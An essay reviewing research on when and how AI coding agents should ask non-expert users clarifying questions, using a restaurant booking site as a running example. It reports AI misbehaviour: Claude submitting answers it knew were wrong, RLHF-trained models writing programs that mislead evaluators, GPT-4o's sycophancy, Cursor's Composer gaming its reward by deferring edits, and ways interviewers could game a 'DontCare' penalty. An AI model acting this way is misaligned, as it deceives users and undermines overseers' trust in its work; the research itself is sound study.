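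Claude did not always ask for help when it noticed a problem. On database tasks where Claude could ask for help, an AI judge attributed 20 of Claude's failures to pursuing the wrong aim or making something up. In eight of these, Claude had clear evidence that its answer was wrong but submitted it anyway.

The most important result on timing comes from an ablation on the database tasks. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the request and let it ask questions, but took away the tools for opening the database, running queries and reading the notes on business rules. Its recall fell from 61% to 11%. Recall fell least for contradictions, because many of them are in the request itself.

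An interview based on the request alone would therefore have missed most of these gaps. But the annotators planted gaps that an agent finds by exploring, so we can't infer from the drop how common such gaps are in ordinary work. The ablation also stopped the agent from exploring, which is different from making it ask before it builds. In SWE-Clar, the agents that asked first had already read the files, as an agent in plan mode can. Trinh and colleagues did not test an agent that explores everything, asks its questions and only then writes the query. Such an agent might find nearly as many gaps as one that asks along the way.

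### Rewarding good questions

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earned a high reward. Each question that identified a planted gap added 0.3 points to the reward, and each irrelevant or repeated question subtracted 0.1. At the end of the task, the share of gaps the model had found was also added, so finding three of four added 0.75.

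After training on 120 tasks, the model had better recall and precision on 30 tasks it had not seen, and it passed more of them. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests that the model learned something general about detecting missing information, although 30 tasks of each kind is a small test.

The reward also determines how much the model should be willing to bother people. In a task with four gaps, a question that hits a new one is worth 0.3 plus 0.25, or 0.55 points, and a miss costs 0.1. If $p$ is the chance of a hit, asking pays when

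$$0.55p - 0.1(1 - p) > 0, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{0.1}{0.65} \approx 0.15.$$

The reward favours asking a question even if it has only about a one in six chance of being useful. An engineer at the next desk might tolerate such questions, but a restaurant owner in the middle of a shift probably wouldn't. A higher penalty for unhelpful questions would make the model more selective about asking, but it would also make more wrong guesses.

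### How fast an answer loses its value

Both benchmarks mix the question of when an answer is most useful with the question of whether the agent thinks to ask. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They removed a piece of information from each task, prevented the agent from asking for it, and supplied it later in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the agent normally needed with full instructions.

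They expected an answer to lose value as the agent commits itself. If $V(t)$ is the value of the answer at time $t$, and $C(t)$ is the share of the actions so far that depend on it, then

$$V(t) \le V(0)\,(1 - C(t)).$$

When half of the agent's work so far depends on the missing fact, the answer is worth at most half of what it was worth at the start. It can be worth even less if fitting the fact into that work causes new problems.

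On short office tasks of 6 to 20 actions, the benefit of learning the goal fell quickly as the task went on. Agents succeeded 78% of the time if they learned the goal at the 10% mark, 50% at the 30% mark and 39% at the 70% mark, compared with 40% if they never learned it. By the 70% mark, an agent that should have produced a spreadsheet had often finished the job in another format.

The timing of questions mattered less in coding. The next table gives success rates on repairs to existing software, again counting a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked.

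| What was missing | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | In the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, or what to deliver | 46% | 86% | 67% | 71% | 83% |
| Constraint, or a rule to follow | 56% | 81% | 74% | 68% | 81% |
| Input, or which data to use | 63% | 100% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

Early answers were best for all three, but late answers were still better than none. This contradicts the claim in Gulati and colleagues' abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. Late answers may be more useful in coding because an agent can edit a file and run the tests again. Each row covers only 21 to 31 combinations of task and model, so the exact figures mean little. For instance, agents probably don't do better when they get the goal at the 90% mark than at the 50% mark. The general decline is more believable because wasted work also grew, from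 an average of 0.7 actions when the answer came at the 10% mark to 10.4 at the 90% mark.

Agents are poor at choosing when to ask questions. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office work, with a prompt warning that information might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

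One way to get questions sooner is to have a second agent look for gaps. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) tested this on software repair tasks with some details removed. One agent wrote the code while the other watched for missing information. Together they solved 69.4% of the tasks, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that did both jobs. Both setups used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Vaughan (2026) reports in *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess*, a blog post about the study, that the pair asked 42% of their questions early in the work and 43% in the middle. The single agent asked 44% of its questions late, when it had probably already settled on an approach. This fits Gulati and colleagues' results, but timing may not explain the whole gain, because the second agent may also have asked better questions. Asking more questions didn't help by itself. Vaughan reports that another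 model, Kimi K2.6, asked 8.7 questions per task, against about 3 for Claude in the tasks where it asked any, and solved the same 69.4%.

### New projects and existing code

Much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks comes from the kind of work they test. SWE-Clar's jobs are new projects. Usually only the client knows the missing requirements, such as the refund rule, and the agent won't discover them by writing more code. HiL-Bench's tasks all involve an existing program or database, and the questions arise from what is already there, such as which of seven rating columns to use.

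Answers were most useful at the start even in Gulati and colleagues' coding tasks, which were all repairs to existing programs. But an agent has to look at an existing program before it knows what to ask, whereas in a new project it can work out most of the questions from the request and from what similar programs need.

The benchmarks also differ in scoring. Li and colleagues don't penalise extra questions, whereas Ask-F1 does. HiL-Bench's simulated colleague treats very broad questions as irrelevant, so a question like "How should refunds work?" might earn no credit there, even if it would get a useful answer from a restaurant owner. In both benchmarks, the simulated person can answer every question that matters for the test, but the owner won't have all those answers.

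When she asks for gift vouchers a month after the launch, the agent has to work on existing code instead of a new project. It may find that each booking record has room for only one payment, which raises a question about guests who pay half of a deposit with a voucher and half by card. If they cancel in time, do they get the voucher half back as money or as a new voucher? She can easily answer that, but it would have been odd to ask her before the site had vouchers.

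### A policy that combines the two

An agent could get most of the benefit of both approaches by inspecting the project first, asking most of its questions before it builds, and interrupting later only for new issues where a mistake would be serious.

1. The agent reads the existing files and data, and tries out the current program, without changing anything. For a new site, there may be little to read.
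2. It asks about goals and rules, because these affect the most work, and goes through a fixed list of topics, like the tree in Zhou and colleagues' method.
3. It writes the answers into a requirements document, together with any assumptions it has made, and the user corrects what is wrong.
4. While it builds, it compares each new decision with that document. If the document doesn't settle a matter that is cheap to change, the agent picks a sensible option and records it. If a wrong choice would be expensive, it asks.
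5. When an answer overturns an earlier assumption, it updates the document, changes the code that depended on the assumption and runs the tests again.

The written record is meant to prevent the forgetting and confusion seen when agents received requirements piecemeal. Li and colleagues likewise recommend that agents explicitly update their requirements and plans when a later answer changes an assumption.

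Choosing which questions to ask in the second step is difficult. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents often miss necessary questions when the model decides for itself whether to ask, as in Edwards and Schuster's approach. It proposes generating a broad set of possible questions, then keeping those whose answers would change how the program behaves. With a limit of five questions per problem, this gave the best balance of precision and recall for all four coding agents tested. The filter is useful for the owner, who shouldn't have to answer questions that don't affect the program.

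For the fourth step, *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent rate from 0 to 1, before every action, how much the request leaves open. The agent must ask if the rating reaches a set threshold. A rating of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state, and 1 means that critical details are missing. The rule could also account for how much trouble a mistake would cause. If $p$ is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, $R$ is the trouble of correcting it later and $c$ is the trouble of interrupting the user, the agent should ask when $pR > c$.

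Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent would guess wrong about the vouchers, and that the owner would later need two hours to sort out refunds and test the site again. Guessing would then lose her 36 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if answering takes her two minutes. If there is a 10% chance that she'd prefer another date format, and changing it takes a minute, guessing would lose her only six seconds on average, so the agent should choose a format without asking.

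The weak point is the agent's estimate of $p$, because agents can be confident and wrong. Many of the GPT models' failures in HiL-Bench came from acting on false beliefs, and giving the models the option to ask barely changed this. An agent that finds nothing unclear about refunds will set $p$ near zero and never ask, however harmful a mistake would be. So the fixed list of topics should include any where a mistake would do serious harm, such as payments and private data, and the agent should ask about the user's rules for these even when its estimate of $p$ is low.

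None of these studies tested the whole sequence. A fair trial would give the same agent new projects and later changes to them, and compare asking only at the start, asking at any time, and the combined policy. It should also measure how long the user spends answering and how long the agent waits. The owner may not answer a Saturday evening question until Sunday, so it would matter whether the agent can keep working on the parts of the site that don't depend on her answer.

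## Whether guidance can help with a question the user cannot answer

An agent's questions, however well timed, can only bring out what the user already knows. The restaurant owner can give her refund rule when asked about deposits, but she can't say whether the database should lock a record during checkout, no matter how often the agent asks.

Most tests of clarifying questions avoid the problem of a user who cannot answer by giving the simulated user all the answers. Li and colleagues conclude that even with a fully informed client, asking closes only part of the gap to complete requirements. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026) uses a hidden model with access to the reference specification to select which missing point the simulated user explains next, which is help that real users don't have. The simulated users in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026) are more realistic because they span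 five levels from novice to expert, each with its own typical way of declining to answer.

When the owner declines to answer a question, the agent can still offer her choices or recommend an answer. It can also describe consequences, show her a prototype, restate the code in plain language or teach her a little computing.

### Choices and recommended answers

The closed questions that Zhou and colleagues use are enough for the refund rule, because the owner can recognise her rule among the options. But she can't choose between two ways of locking a database record any better than she could answer the open question. She might pick one at random, and nobody reading her answer later could tell that she had guessed. Choosing "staff only" also wouldn't guarantee that the finished site keeps guests' phone numbers private.

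A recommended answer, or default, lets a user move on when she can't decide. There is very little evidence on how people use such defaults, and it comes from a small study in which Zhou and colleagues tried their interview on a real person.

One hired non-expert worked through ten cases with GPT-5, which wrote a new version of the requirements document after every three topics. The alignment score rose as the interview went on, and the participant said the method allowed detailed and in-depth control. The rise is weak evidence that the method works, because a longer interview adds material to the document and the score doesn't penalise unwanted features. There was also no comparison with the same participant using free dialogue. The participant worked from requirements the researchers supplied, and so had many of the answers in front of them, as a simulated client does.

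### A tool that watches for slow websites

In one of the ten cases, a person does leave decisions to the model. The person asks for a tool that monitors how fast a website loads and warns when it slows down. The interviewer asks three questions and says that an unsure user can accept the recommended option.

- Alerts can be quiet, balanced or sensitive. The interviewer recommends balanced.
- "Slow" can refer to the time until the main content appears or the time until the server sends its first byte of data. The interviewer recommends a third option, "not sure", which lets the system choose the measures.
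- Coverage can be basic and global, can focus on mainland China and on mobile and weak networks, or can include only the user's main markets. The interviewer recommends the second.

The user replies "recommended" to the first two questions but overrules the model on the third by picking global coverage, perhaps because the supplied requirements already answered that question.

Zhou and colleagues list nine marks for the part of the resulting document on user experience.

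| Intended requirement | Mark |
|---|---|
| Web interface for daily monitoring | 1 |
| Programming interface, through which other software can use the tool | 0 |
| Command-line tool, for technical staff who type commands | 0 |
| Views by hour, minute and second | 0.5 |
| Filters by place and network | 0.5 |
| Live dashboard | 1 |
| Long-term trends | 1 |
| Immediate test results | 1 |
| Little extra load on the monitored site | 0.5 |

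The marks add up to 5.5 out of 9, or 0.61. This is close to the average of 0.558 for the same part of the document when GPT-5 interviewed simulated users.

The recommended answers probably didn't cause the two zeros, because none of the published questions is about a programming interface or a command-line tool. The hired user could presumably have asked for both, since they were in the intended requirements. A shop owner who wanted the same software might never have heard of either. She could accept every recommended answer and still not get them, because a recommendation can only help with a decision that somebody has raised.

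The document also includes a notice about compliance in China and settings for weak networks, which both resemble the coverage option the user had turned down. They may have come from another topic. If they came from the recommendation, the user's refusal had little effect, and a non-expert probably wouldn't notice this in a long document.

### When a default is better than a choice

The main objection to defaults is that they replace the user's judgment with the model's. If the owner replies "recommended" to the question about deposits, the model may make deposits refundable at any time and base later topics on a rule she never wanted. Zhou and colleagues concede that early misunderstandings can grow this way, and they don't intend the method for safety-critical uses.

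The template their system uses to summarize answers adds to this risk. It has headings for features, technical points, screen elements and interactions, but no place to record who made each decision, so a later reader can't tell an accepted default from a considered choice. The interviewer asked the hired user to give a confidence level with each answer, but the published reply contains none. Labeling each point as the user's choice or the model's would be simple, and would let the owner revisit the model's choices after seeing the site.

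On the other hand, without a default the owner may guess. If she picks at random among three options she doesn't understand, she gets the one she would have wanted a third of the time, so a default that suits half of all restaurants would serve her better. For a question she understands, such as refunds, such a default would be worse than asking her. A default is therefore most useful where she knows little and nearly every restaurant would want the same thing.

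| Decision | Would nearly every restaurant want the same? | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Whether strangers can read guests' phone numbers | Yes | The model, with a test to confirm the result |
| Whether two guests can pay for the same table | Yes | The model, with a test to confirm the result |
| How long to hold a table during payment | No, but many could live with ten minutes | The model at first, and the owner can change it |
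| When guests get their deposits back | No | The owner |

This also assumes that the model supplies a sound default, which it may not. Mancas and Mancas (2026), in *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, describe an app for managing school trips. One of them, a primary-school teacher with no background in software development, wrote most of the specification, and the other, a database expert, added four technical requirements. Google AI Studio built the app in about seven minutes, but testing it took more than 24 working hours.

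The pair left out any rule against entering the same trip twice, to see whether the tool would add one. It didn't, and the app let them record two trips by the same class to the same art museum on the same day. The specification did include rules about pupils' ages, and the tool's summary listed them among the app's strict checks. The app's calendar blocked birth dates that were too early, but users could get around this by typing the date. This is only an illustration, since it involves a single app and an expert was on hand. But a database designer would add a rule against duplicates without asking, while a non-expert working alone might not notice it was missing until the totals came out wrong.

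### Options explained by their consequences

A person who can't judge a technical option can often judge how it would affect her business. In the monitoring case, for example, the interviewer explains that sensitive alerts come earlier but include more false alarms.

The agent should tell the owner that holding the last table for ten minutes helps a slow guest, but also makes the table unavailable to other guests for ten minutes on a Saturday night if someone closes the browser halfway through booking. She can weigh these effects without knowing what a database lock is. The agent hardly needs to explain the consequences of the refund rule, or of keeping phone numbers private, which she already wants. But explaining consequences could help her decide whether staff should be able to open the guest list at home, since somebody might lose a phone with the list on it.

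But the model also writes the descriptions of the options, which can bias the user's choice. In the monitoring case, it lists a drawback for sensitive alerts but none for the balanced setting it recommends, which it describes as giving early detection without excessive noise. A fairer description would add that balanced alerts can miss a small slowdown that sensitive alerts would catch.

Researchers have begun to test tools that reveal such decisions, but not yet with people like the owner. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) compares one such tool with Claude Code. One of its tasks resembles the guest-list problem, because participants had to control which users of a website could see information about which papers. However, all the participants reported moderate to high proficiency in Python.

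### Prototypes to react to

The owner may find it easier to object to something than to describe what she wants. If she clicks through a rough version of the site and it offers a full refund an hour before dinner, she will say that's wrong. To show her what happens when two guests try to book the last table, the agent could put their screens side by side, with one button that makes both pay at once. She would then see the message the second guest gets and could decide whether to offer a waiting list instead. The agent could also show her the site as a stranger sees it, but she would see only the pages it had selected, which might not include the address that leaks the guest list.

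An agent can learn from a user's reaction that something is wrong, but not necessarily why. *UserSWE* (2026) models this with simulated users who describe a problem either precisely or as a vague impression. Some offer no cause, some guess the cause correctly, and some suggest a plausible but mistaken one, which they drop if the agent gives them a good reason.

A user's reaction can also become a lasting check. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) lets users state what should happen by selecting buttons, text and stored data in the running web application. For example, a user can require that applying a discount code changes the displayed total and that the new total survives a reload. The system then searches the code for any path that breaks the rule. The same code and rule always give the same result, because the system doesn't run the program or use a language model to judge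 the code.

The system caught all 30 faults that the researchers planted in four applications, with no false alarms. The best language model caught 26. But every planted fault broke a rule that the system can express. Vir and colleagues also found 23 failures when they had three AI systems build four applications in stages, and the researchers' rules could fully express 11 of these. One of those applications scheduled workshop speakers, each of whom could fill only one slot. All three AI systems dropped that rule after a later request allowed several speakers per slot. A saved rule could catch this kind of loss, which would help the owner when gift vouchers disturb her deposits.

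It would not help with the last table, because race conditions show up only when a program runs, and the system deliberately leaves them out. It's also hard to see how she could state the rule about phone numbers by clicking, since a stranger who opens the guest list's address doesn't press any button on her site. The evaluation tested the checker and language models, so whether non-programmers can write good rules with the system is still unknown.

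### Code restated as plain-language steps

A system can tell the user what a program does instead of showing her the code. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version of this for spreadsheets. The user types a request, and a model turns it into Python code that she never sees. The system then translates the code back into short steps in ordinary language, which she can edit and run again. The steps come from the code, so they are a better guide to what the program does than a model's account of what the program was meant to do.

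One task was to find how many Super Bowls the city of New Orleans had won. In one attempt, the code instead counted the games played in New Orleans. The participant saw from the steps that the program had selected rows by host city, and redirected it to the column of winners. Catching the mistake took some knowledge of football but no knowledge of Python.

Liu and colleagues compared 12 people who had these steps with 12 who had general guidance on phrasing requests. Everyone finished all three tasks. People with the steps took about 33 minutes on average and the others about 28, but neither this difference nor the difference in the number of attempts was statistically significant. The steps did help people recover from mistakes. Those who had them were better at recognising a partial answer and building on it, and they moved on to a next step 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group.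 They also said they trusted the results more, which helps only if the results are right. Many participants already had experience with formulas or programming, and the method assumes that users already have a clear idea of what they want.

de Alfaro, Aubert and colleagues (2026), in *Plainbook*, go further and make the plain-language descriptions the main text of a data analysis. Their system generates hidden code from each description and changes the code only when a change in the description requires it. Users check values instead of code. They can run one step on simplified data, or test whether any records went missing between two steps. They can also ask an AI model of their choice whether the code matches its description.

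The owner could easily correct a step that said "Return the deposit whenever the guest cancels." It would be harder for her to see that two guests could book the last table. The steps "Check that a table is free. Take the deposit. Record the booking." all look right, but they allow a double booking when two guests go through them at the same time. Plainbook avoids such problems by always running its steps in order, which a public booking site can't do. For the guest list, the step might simply say "Send the guest list." She would have to notice that no earlier step checks who is asking, and people easily overlook what is missing.

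### Explanations that teach

Even with all this help, the owner still depends on the agent to raise the next technical problem. If she learned why these problems happen, she might raise some herself. Many people hope to learn by vibe coding. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey, novices put more weight on learning and experimentation than the other groups. Non-developers more often left the code entirely to the AI. Fawzy and colleagues recommend that tools give less experienced users more explanations, point out errors and signal uncertainty.

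Using an AI assistant doesn't automatically teach people much, however. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 people, mostly professional or freelance programmers, to work with or without an AI assistant. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used, then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The largest gap was on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people need most when they check an agent's work. The group with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

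People in the experiment learned less about something new to them, but the experiment doesn't show that they lost skills they already had. How they used the assistant also seems to have affected how much they learned.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
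| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. People chose their own way of working, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. The groups were also tiny, but other trials found a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, mainly among those who had it explain concepts. In another set of trials, with 1,222 people, assistance lowered later unaided performance,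 mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

Everyone in Shen and Tamkin's experiment could already program, and they used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less from the user. The owner would also be learning something different, since she doesn't need to write or debug Python. An explanation might be enough to improve her instructions even if it would earn her few marks on that quiz.

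She would learn little about computing from the refund rule. For the guest list, a short explanation of why a login screen isn't enough could prompt her to have the agent test whether strangers can read the list, and to ask for the same test when the agent adds a page of customers' receipts. If the agent also explained how double bookings happen, she might wonder, when she later adds gift vouchers, whether two people could spend the same voucher at once. A default could have prevented double bookings just as well, but it wouldn't have given her a reason to ask about vouchers.

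## Whether non-experts' reactions can train the agent

When the restaurant owner answers a question, skips it or says she doesn't understand it, her reaction is also evidence of how good the question was. Developers could collect such reactions from thousands of users and train the next version of the agent on them, which would be much cheaper than paying software engineers to grade interviews. But this training only helps if the reactions of people who can't judge software still point towards better software.

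### From hired raters to users

Companies commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Hired raters compare or score answers, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and training strengthens the kinds of answer it scores highly. Reinforcement learning from user feedback does the same with ratings from people using the product. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model for Meta's chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, the hearts that users can attach to a message. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a reward model first learned to predict hearts from a million examples. When training put the heaviest weight on this reward, users left 28% more hearts in a live test, but the model's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Too much of this training could also make the model keep ending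 its messages with "Bye! Sending Love!"

A heart reaction may be a reasonable way to judge a chat message, but it is weak evidence about the quality of a booking site. Suppose the owner tries two versions of her site, one of which can double-book a table. Both work when she clicks through them, so she picks the one with nicer colours. A reward model trained on her choices would learn about colours and nothing about double bookings. She may even prefer the faulty version if the other makes staff log in more often. Zhou and colleagues likewise argue that non-experts in software development find it hard to compare or rate outputs, so they look for a signal in the interview instead.

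### A penalty for "DontCare"

The user reward $U$ penalises the interviewing model for the share of its questions that the user dismisses with "DontCare":

$$U(S) = -\frac{\text{number of "DontCare" replies in } S}{|S|}$$

Here $S$ is the conversation on one topic and $|S|$ is the number of replies. Suppose the interviewer asks the owner five questions about deposits, and she replies "DontCare" to the one about how the site should number its receipts. The reward is −1/5, or −0.2. If she had dismissed three of the five, it would be −0.6. The best possible reward is 0. She never has to judge the requirements document or the program.

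Zhou and colleagues trained a fairly small model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to conduct the interview, first on 700 examples and then through practice interviews with simulated users. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the requirements documents and o4-mini revised the tree of topics, both without further training. The practice interviews covered only two of the document's five parts, the product overview and the core functions. Results on the other three (non-functional requirements, business rules and user experience) therefore show whether the training carries over to topics the model did not practise.

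They then added two rewards from a language model that stands in for an expert. The progressive reward $G_i$ is 1 if the summary of topic $i$ covers intended requirements that the earlier summaries missed, and 0 otherwise. The outcome reward is the alignment score $A$ of the finished document. For an interview with $n$ topics, the total is

$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(G_i + U_i) + 0.5A.$$

Suppose an interview has three topics, with user rewards of −0.2, 0 and −0.25. Two of the summaries add something new, and the document scores 0.6. The total reward is (2 − 0.45)/3 + 0.3, or about 0.82. The user's replies lower the total by only 0.15, while the two expert-style rewards contribute 0.97.

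### A gain of 0.004

The table shows the alignment scores after each kind of training. In the first three columns, the supporting models were the same as in training. In the last column, GPT-5 wrote the documents and revised the tree.

| Training | Two practised parts | Three other parts | All five parts | All five parts, with GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 0.580 | 0.500 | 0.532 | 0.616 |
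| User reward | 0.609 | 0.487 | 0.536 | 0.629 |
| User and outcome rewards | 0.578 | 0.501 | 0.532 | 0.655 |
| All three rewards | 0.620 | 0.518 | 0.559 | 0.659 |

One of Zhou and colleagues' tables lists the first overall average as 0.527. This is probably a mistake, because the scores for the five parts average 0.532, which matches their other table. Using 0.527 would make the gain from the user reward look twice as large.

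Zhou and colleagues conclude that signals from non-experts alone are enough to improve alignment. The average for the practised parts rose by 5%, which supports this. But the overall average rose only from 0.532 to 0.536, about a sixth of a requirement on a site with 40, because two of the other three parts got worse. Non-functional requirements fell from 0.539 to 0.522 and business rules from 0.524 to 0.496. These are the parts where the owner most needs good questions, since her refund rule is a business rule and the protection of her guest list is a non-functional requirement.

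With GPT-5, every part improved at least slightly, and the overall gain was 0.013, or about half a requirement. Using all three rewards together produced a gain of about one requirement in the training configuration and nearly two with GPT-5. But the expert-style rewards depend on a list of everything the user wants, and nobody has such a list for a real restaurant owner.

It is also hard to tell which reward caused the gains. Adding the outcome reward to the user reward eliminated the small gain in the training configuration, yet produced most of the total gain with GPT-5. Given an inconsistency that large, a difference of 0.004 looks like chance. No run used the expert-style rewards alone, so the user reward's contribution to the best scores is unknown.

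The simulated users' feedback was also better informed than a real user's would be, yet the gains were small. The simulated users' "DontCare" replies and the AI judge's list of requirements came from the same hidden document, so the user reward indicated whether each question was about something that could count towards the grade.

### Relevance without correctness

"DontCare" shows that a question was irrelevant to the user, but not whether the model understood the answers to the relevant questions. If the owner says 48 hours and the model writes 24 in its summary, the user reward stays the same.

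A model could also raise this reward by asking only a few safe questions. Suppose one interviewer asks ten questions, gets three "DontCare" replies and learns seven things about the restaurant, for a reward of −0.3. Another asks only whether guests should be able to book online and whether they should get a confirmation. Neither question is irrelevant, so its reward is 0, the maximum, although it has learned almost nothing. Zhou and colleagues found that interviews became shorter during training and regard this as greater efficiency. That is plausible for the parts the model practised, where scores rose. For business rules, where the user reward lowered the score, the model may have asked too little.

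The model can also avoid the penalty by using jargon, because a user who doesn't understand a question replies "DontKnow", which isn't penalised. The reward therefore doesn't encourage the model to rephrase a question about database locks as one about guests and tables. It could even favour an irrelevant question in technical language over the same question in plain words, because the user can dismiss only the plain version as irrelevant.

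Honest answers cause the most serious problem. If the agent asks whether the server should check who is requesting the guest list, the owner might well say she doesn't care how the server works. She may mean that she expects the agent to take care of it. Her reply would lower the reward for asking, as if the question had wasted her time, and after enough such replies the agent would stop asking about access to private data.

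### Training that makes errors more convincing

Rewarding approval of the finished work has a different problem. In the standard experiment on it, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to write programs that people would accept as correct. In a pilot study, their evaluators had mostly relied on two or three simple tests, so the training rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its task. Whether a program passed these tests predicted an evaluator's verdict almost as well as another evaluator's verdict did.

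Ten students with Python experience then judged programs from before and after the training. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs that evaluators accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After training, evaluators' approval rose by 14 percentage points, while the share of correct programs hardly changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the rise wasn't due to carelessness. The wrong programs had become harder to read, contained fewer of the common mistakes that evaluators look for first, and tended to pass the tests that evaluators thought of. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for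 the original model's program.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing all of the benchmark's tests instead, more programs were correct and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The harm therefore came from the incomplete check, not from reinforcement learning itself. The restaurant owner's check is even less complete than the students'. She makes a few bookings and looks at the confirmations, so training on her approval would reward a site for getting those bookings and confirmations right.

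Later research has found similar effects outside programming. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds of misleading language before and after RLHF, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%, and all four kinds became more common in a marketplace-based test. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how people's preferences can push a reward model, and then the model it trains, towards uncritical agreement.

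Something similar happened with GPT-4o, which had a very large number of users. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update whose training included an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the model became noticeably more eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this reward and other changes had probably weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but people in a small trial liked it, so OpenAI released the update, then began withdrawing it three days later. Trials that measure approval can't detect faults, such as flattery, that make people rate a model more highly.

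### Too few questions, or too many

Training on users' reactions can also make an agent ask too many or too few questions, depending on which reactions are rewarded. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A reward model trained on those ratings therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions, even though the question may have been the reason the answer was good.

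A missing thumbs-up is ambiguous, since the owner may leave a good question unrated because she was busy answering it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that implicit feedback contains no definite negatives and that selection bias distorts it further.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the coding company Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on what users do after a response, such as whether they keep the agent's edits or send a dissatisfied reply. Cursor can produce a new version every five hours. In a live comparison, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied replies 3.13% less often. This is good evidence that real users' reactions can improve a coding agent on these measures.

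Part of Composer's reward came from the edits themselves, so it could avoid penalties by not writing code. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, which would look careful to an outside observer. The team changed the reward because Composer would otherwise have edited less and less.

Cursor's measures would also be less informative with the restaurant owner. She would keep nearly every edit, just as she would approve nearly everything Hedwig proposed, and would complain only about faults she could see. An edit that left her guest list exposed could therefore count as a success for months.

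### Rewarding questions that change the result

The reward can come from sources other than users' reactions. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured which missing information matters, then trained a model to ask for it. When they removed different kinds of information from descriptions of software faults, a coding agent's success rate in repairing the faults fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Information about the error, such as an error message, had the strongest association with success, followed by details of how to make the repair, although the ranking is uncertain.

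Their reward scores each set of questions in four stages:

1. The questions should not ask for information that is already in the request.
2. They should differ from one another and from the questions the model asks about other tasks.
3. The user should be able to answer them. In the experiment, this means that the answer is in the full description.
4. They should concern the kinds of information that most affect success.

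A set that fails a stage earns nothing and skips the remaining stages. The order matters because each stage blocks a way to cheat at a later one. For example, a model could ask which error code appears when the user has just stated it. That question is easy to answer and asks for valuable information, but the answer adds nothing new. A set that passes every stage gets the average of its four scores.

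| Questions from | Repairs solved | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| The new model, before reinforcement learning | 24.2% | 1.5 |
| The new model, without the third stage | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| The new model, without the fourth stage | 32.0% | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The new model, with all four stages | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but with the full description | 41.6% | 0 |

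The new model made only three more repairs than GPT-5 out of 250, so the two are about equal. But it has only 8 billion parameters and asked 41% fewer questions, which would matter to someone in the middle of a dinner service. Without the third stage, it did barely better than with no questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suggest that unanswerable questions do harm by cluttering the information the agent works from. Simulated users could answer only about 37% of even the full version's questions.

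Vijayvargiya and colleagues' reward and Trinh and colleagues' training on planted gaps both require somebody to know what is missing from each task. Developers can arrange this in practice tasks, and the trained model can then question users whose wishes nobody has written down. The reward's weights would have to change for other kinds of work, though. Error messages matter most in software repair, but a new booking site has none yet, and its refund policy and guest privacy may matter most.

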